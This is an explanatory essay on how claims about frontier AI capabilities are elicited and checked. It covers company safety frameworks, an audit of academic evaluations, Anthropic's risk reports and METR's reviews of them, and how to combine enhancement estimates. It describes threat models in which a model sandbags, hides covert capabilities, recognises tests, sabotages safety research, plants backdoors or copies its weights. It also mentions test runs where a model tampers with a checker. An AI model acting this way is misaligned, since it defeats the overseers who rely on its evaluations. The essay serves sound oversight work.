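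Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic makes its case in regular risk reports, so the report covering a given model contains the evidence on elicitation for that model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the 2026 policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

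The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a legal rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that limits the risk of missing a capability or being fooled by sandbagging. The elicitation must also match what misusers could realistically do. Signatories also commit to a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but they choose its size themselves.

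*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes comparing test results with thresholds set in advance, was 21%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, so companies could already write much better frameworks.

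These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. For its worst-case training of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI described a specific attacker in much more detail than a general framework would. The most relevant weakness is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe", which makes it very hard to check a claim that a model is below them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but commitments this vague are difficult to break.

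### Academic papers that leave out the set-up

Academic papers also claim that AI can't do something, but they rarely contain enough information to judge how well they elicited the model's capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models among 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested model with the best one available at the time. The median paper's model was about 10 points behind the best available model on Epoch AI's capability index, or 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This difference grew by about 4 points a year.

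Only 18% of the full texts gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it for most papers. For the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Either the estimated dates inflated the main figure or researchers who record dates also tend to use newer models. Few full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, and only 2% of abstracts did. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

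The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so it can't show how many of their conclusions would change with better elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how shortfalls might compound. They estimate the share of the best available performance that remains after each of several shortcomings, such as an older model, no tools or no scaffold, and multiply the shares to get about 0.12. This applies the independence assumption to losses instead of gains, which they warn is a simplification. Four of the factors also include the effect of changing models, and those four alone multiply to 0.29. Dividing a published score by 0.12 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of what a well-equipped model would get.

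### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a claim and its supporting argument in unusual detail. One section assesses the risk that a misaligned model uses its access inside an organisation to do catastrophic harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors or copying its weights to outside computers. The assessment applies mainly to Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as they stood on 15 July 2026. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in its previous report.

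Several of the argument's eight claims depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This means they probably couldn't work against Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic had seen no severe hidden misalignment, but that counts as evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

Claim 1 is therefore a claim about what models cannot do, and it is particularly hard to test because a model that was very good at hiding its abilities could also hide that skill when tested for it. Anthropic lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

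Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

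A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic omits that METR's reason for agreeing, the model's limited capability, will eventually stop holding. Safeguards can keep working as models improve, at least for a while, but an argument from limited capability gets weaker with every better scaffold and every new model. Anthropic would have to estimate the model's maximum capability again each time.

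The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) objected to a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had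 automated any key field. Such evidence is reassuring, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

In November, METR published a further review, with access to much more of Anthropic's private data than before. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A finding of low risk therefore doesn't show that a model is below a capability threshold, and each claim needs its own evidence.

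Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement as well as its honesty.

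Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing developers is ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Claims about elicited capability are probably among the easier ones to standardise. Such a claim can specify the actor, enhancements, tasks and date, so another team can try to beat the score.

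### When the two estimates disagree

An evaluator may have both an estimate from multiplying the separate gains and a direct test of the combined enhancements, and the two results may fall on opposite sides of the danger threshold. Suppose a developer decides that solving 55% of a set of exploit-writing tasks would be dangerous. The plain model solves 30%, and the relevant actor could use three enhancements, A, B and C. The table shows two invented outcomes. The curve for plain models is straight, as in the earlier worked example, so multiplying the gains predicts the same score as adding the percentage points from each enhancement.

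| | Only the product crosses 55% | Only the direct test crosses 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Points added by A, B and C separately | 7, 10, 13 | 3, 5, 6 |
| Score predicted by the product | 60% | 44% |
| Held-out score of the full stack | 48% (29 of 60 tasks) | 62% (37 of 60 tasks) |
| 95% interval | 36% to 61% | 49% to 73% |
| Likely explanations | Overlap, or a badly built stack | Synergy, or successes that aren't genuine |

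When the product of the separate gains exceeds the threshold but a direct test of the combined enhancements doesn't, the estimate should be based on the direct test, because it measures the combined effect that the product only predicts. But a score of 48% doesn't show that the model can't reach a threshold of 55%. The shortfall from the predicted 60% could be due to overlap between the enhancements, or the engineers could have combined them badly.

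Running the three pairs on the tuning tasks helps show whether the enhancements overlap or something goes wrong when all three run together. If the pairs score 45%, 47% and 47%, as in the earlier example, the pairwise correction gives 49%, so overlap explains the result. If they score 47%, 50% and 53%, each pair improves the score by the sum of its two separate gains, and B and C together do better than all three. In that case, something probably goes wrong when all three run together, such as tool descriptions using up the token budget. The engineers should then fix the stack and use 53% as the best score until they do. The differences are only a few points, so each pair needs many attempts.

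If overlap does explain the result, the developer still needs more held-out tasks. At the same 48% score, about 200 tasks would bring the top of the interval down to 55%. Even if the true score were exactly 48%, only 7 points would remain for future improvements, less than the 8 points METR gained in its own experiment. The developer could reasonably say the model is below the line today, but it would have trouble defending a claim that the model will stay there for another six months.

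When only the direct test exceeds the threshold, the developer should put safeguards in place immediately and investigate afterwards. The low product of the individual gains is not a reason to wait, because it leaves out synergy between the enhancements.

The team should first check the 37 successful transcripts to see whether the model found leaked solutions or tampered with the checker. If it cheated in 9, the remaining 28 successes give a rate of 47%, which is below the threshold again. The team should close the loophole and rerun those 9 tasks. It should then run the frozen stack on new tasks, because the original interval extends down to 49%. Removing each enhancement in turn would also show where the synergy comes from.

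An estimate made by multiplying the gains from separate enhancements can be a good reason to doubt a test that the model failed, but it can't cancel a genuine success. If nobody has combined the enhancements yet, an estimate above the risk threshold is enough reason to build the combination before release, but an estimate below the threshold is not a good enough reason to skip the test.

### The cost of too much caution

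Treating every model that might be dangerous as dangerous has drawbacks. The skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it, so restricting a model can leave software less secure. Frequent false alarms might also teach staff and regulators to ignore thresholds. Amodei argues, in the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, that a company is much more effective at raising standards across the industry if it is at the frontier, so falling behind would also harm safety. This argument has some merit, but almost any company could use it to justify relaxing almost any rule.

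The opposing argument is that some of the harms could be global or irreversible. Stelling and colleagues point out that the aviation and nuclear industries learned partly from accidents, and that AI developers may not get that chance. They also warn that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, standards can fall for all of them. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

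How sure a developer has to be depends on what it would do about the danger. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the line, *L* the loss if it is and nobody acts, *s* the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if

*p > C / (s × L)*

Suppose the loss would be $1 billion. Monitoring and filters that cost $20 million and prevent half of it are worth having if *p* is above 4%. Cancelling the release might prevent all of it but cost $500 million, so it is worth doing only if *p* is above 50%. For a developer who is 90% sure that its model is below the line, *p* is 10%, so it should install the safeguards and release the model.

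These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the loss from a catastrophe with much confidence. But the calculation shows why it is a mistake to argue about whether a model is dangerous without saying which precaution is being considered. It also shows why published weights are a special case: users can remove the safeguards, so *s* is close to zero for every precaution except withholding the weights.

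### Questions to ask about any claim

- Which user does the claim cover, with how much money, time and access to the model, and until what date?
- How many attempts and tokens did each task get, and was the score still rising at the limit?
- Did the testers fine-tune the model, if the user could do so?
- Does the figure come from running the whole stack or from combining separate gains? If it comes from combining them, what did the large ones score in pairs?
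- How many of the failures were refusals, crashes or faults in the tools?
- Is the top of the confidence interval, plus the margin, still below the threshold, and did the developer set both before seeing the result?
- Would the conclusion survive if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests showed, or to have held back on them?
- Who outside the company has seen the evidence, and what could they not publish?
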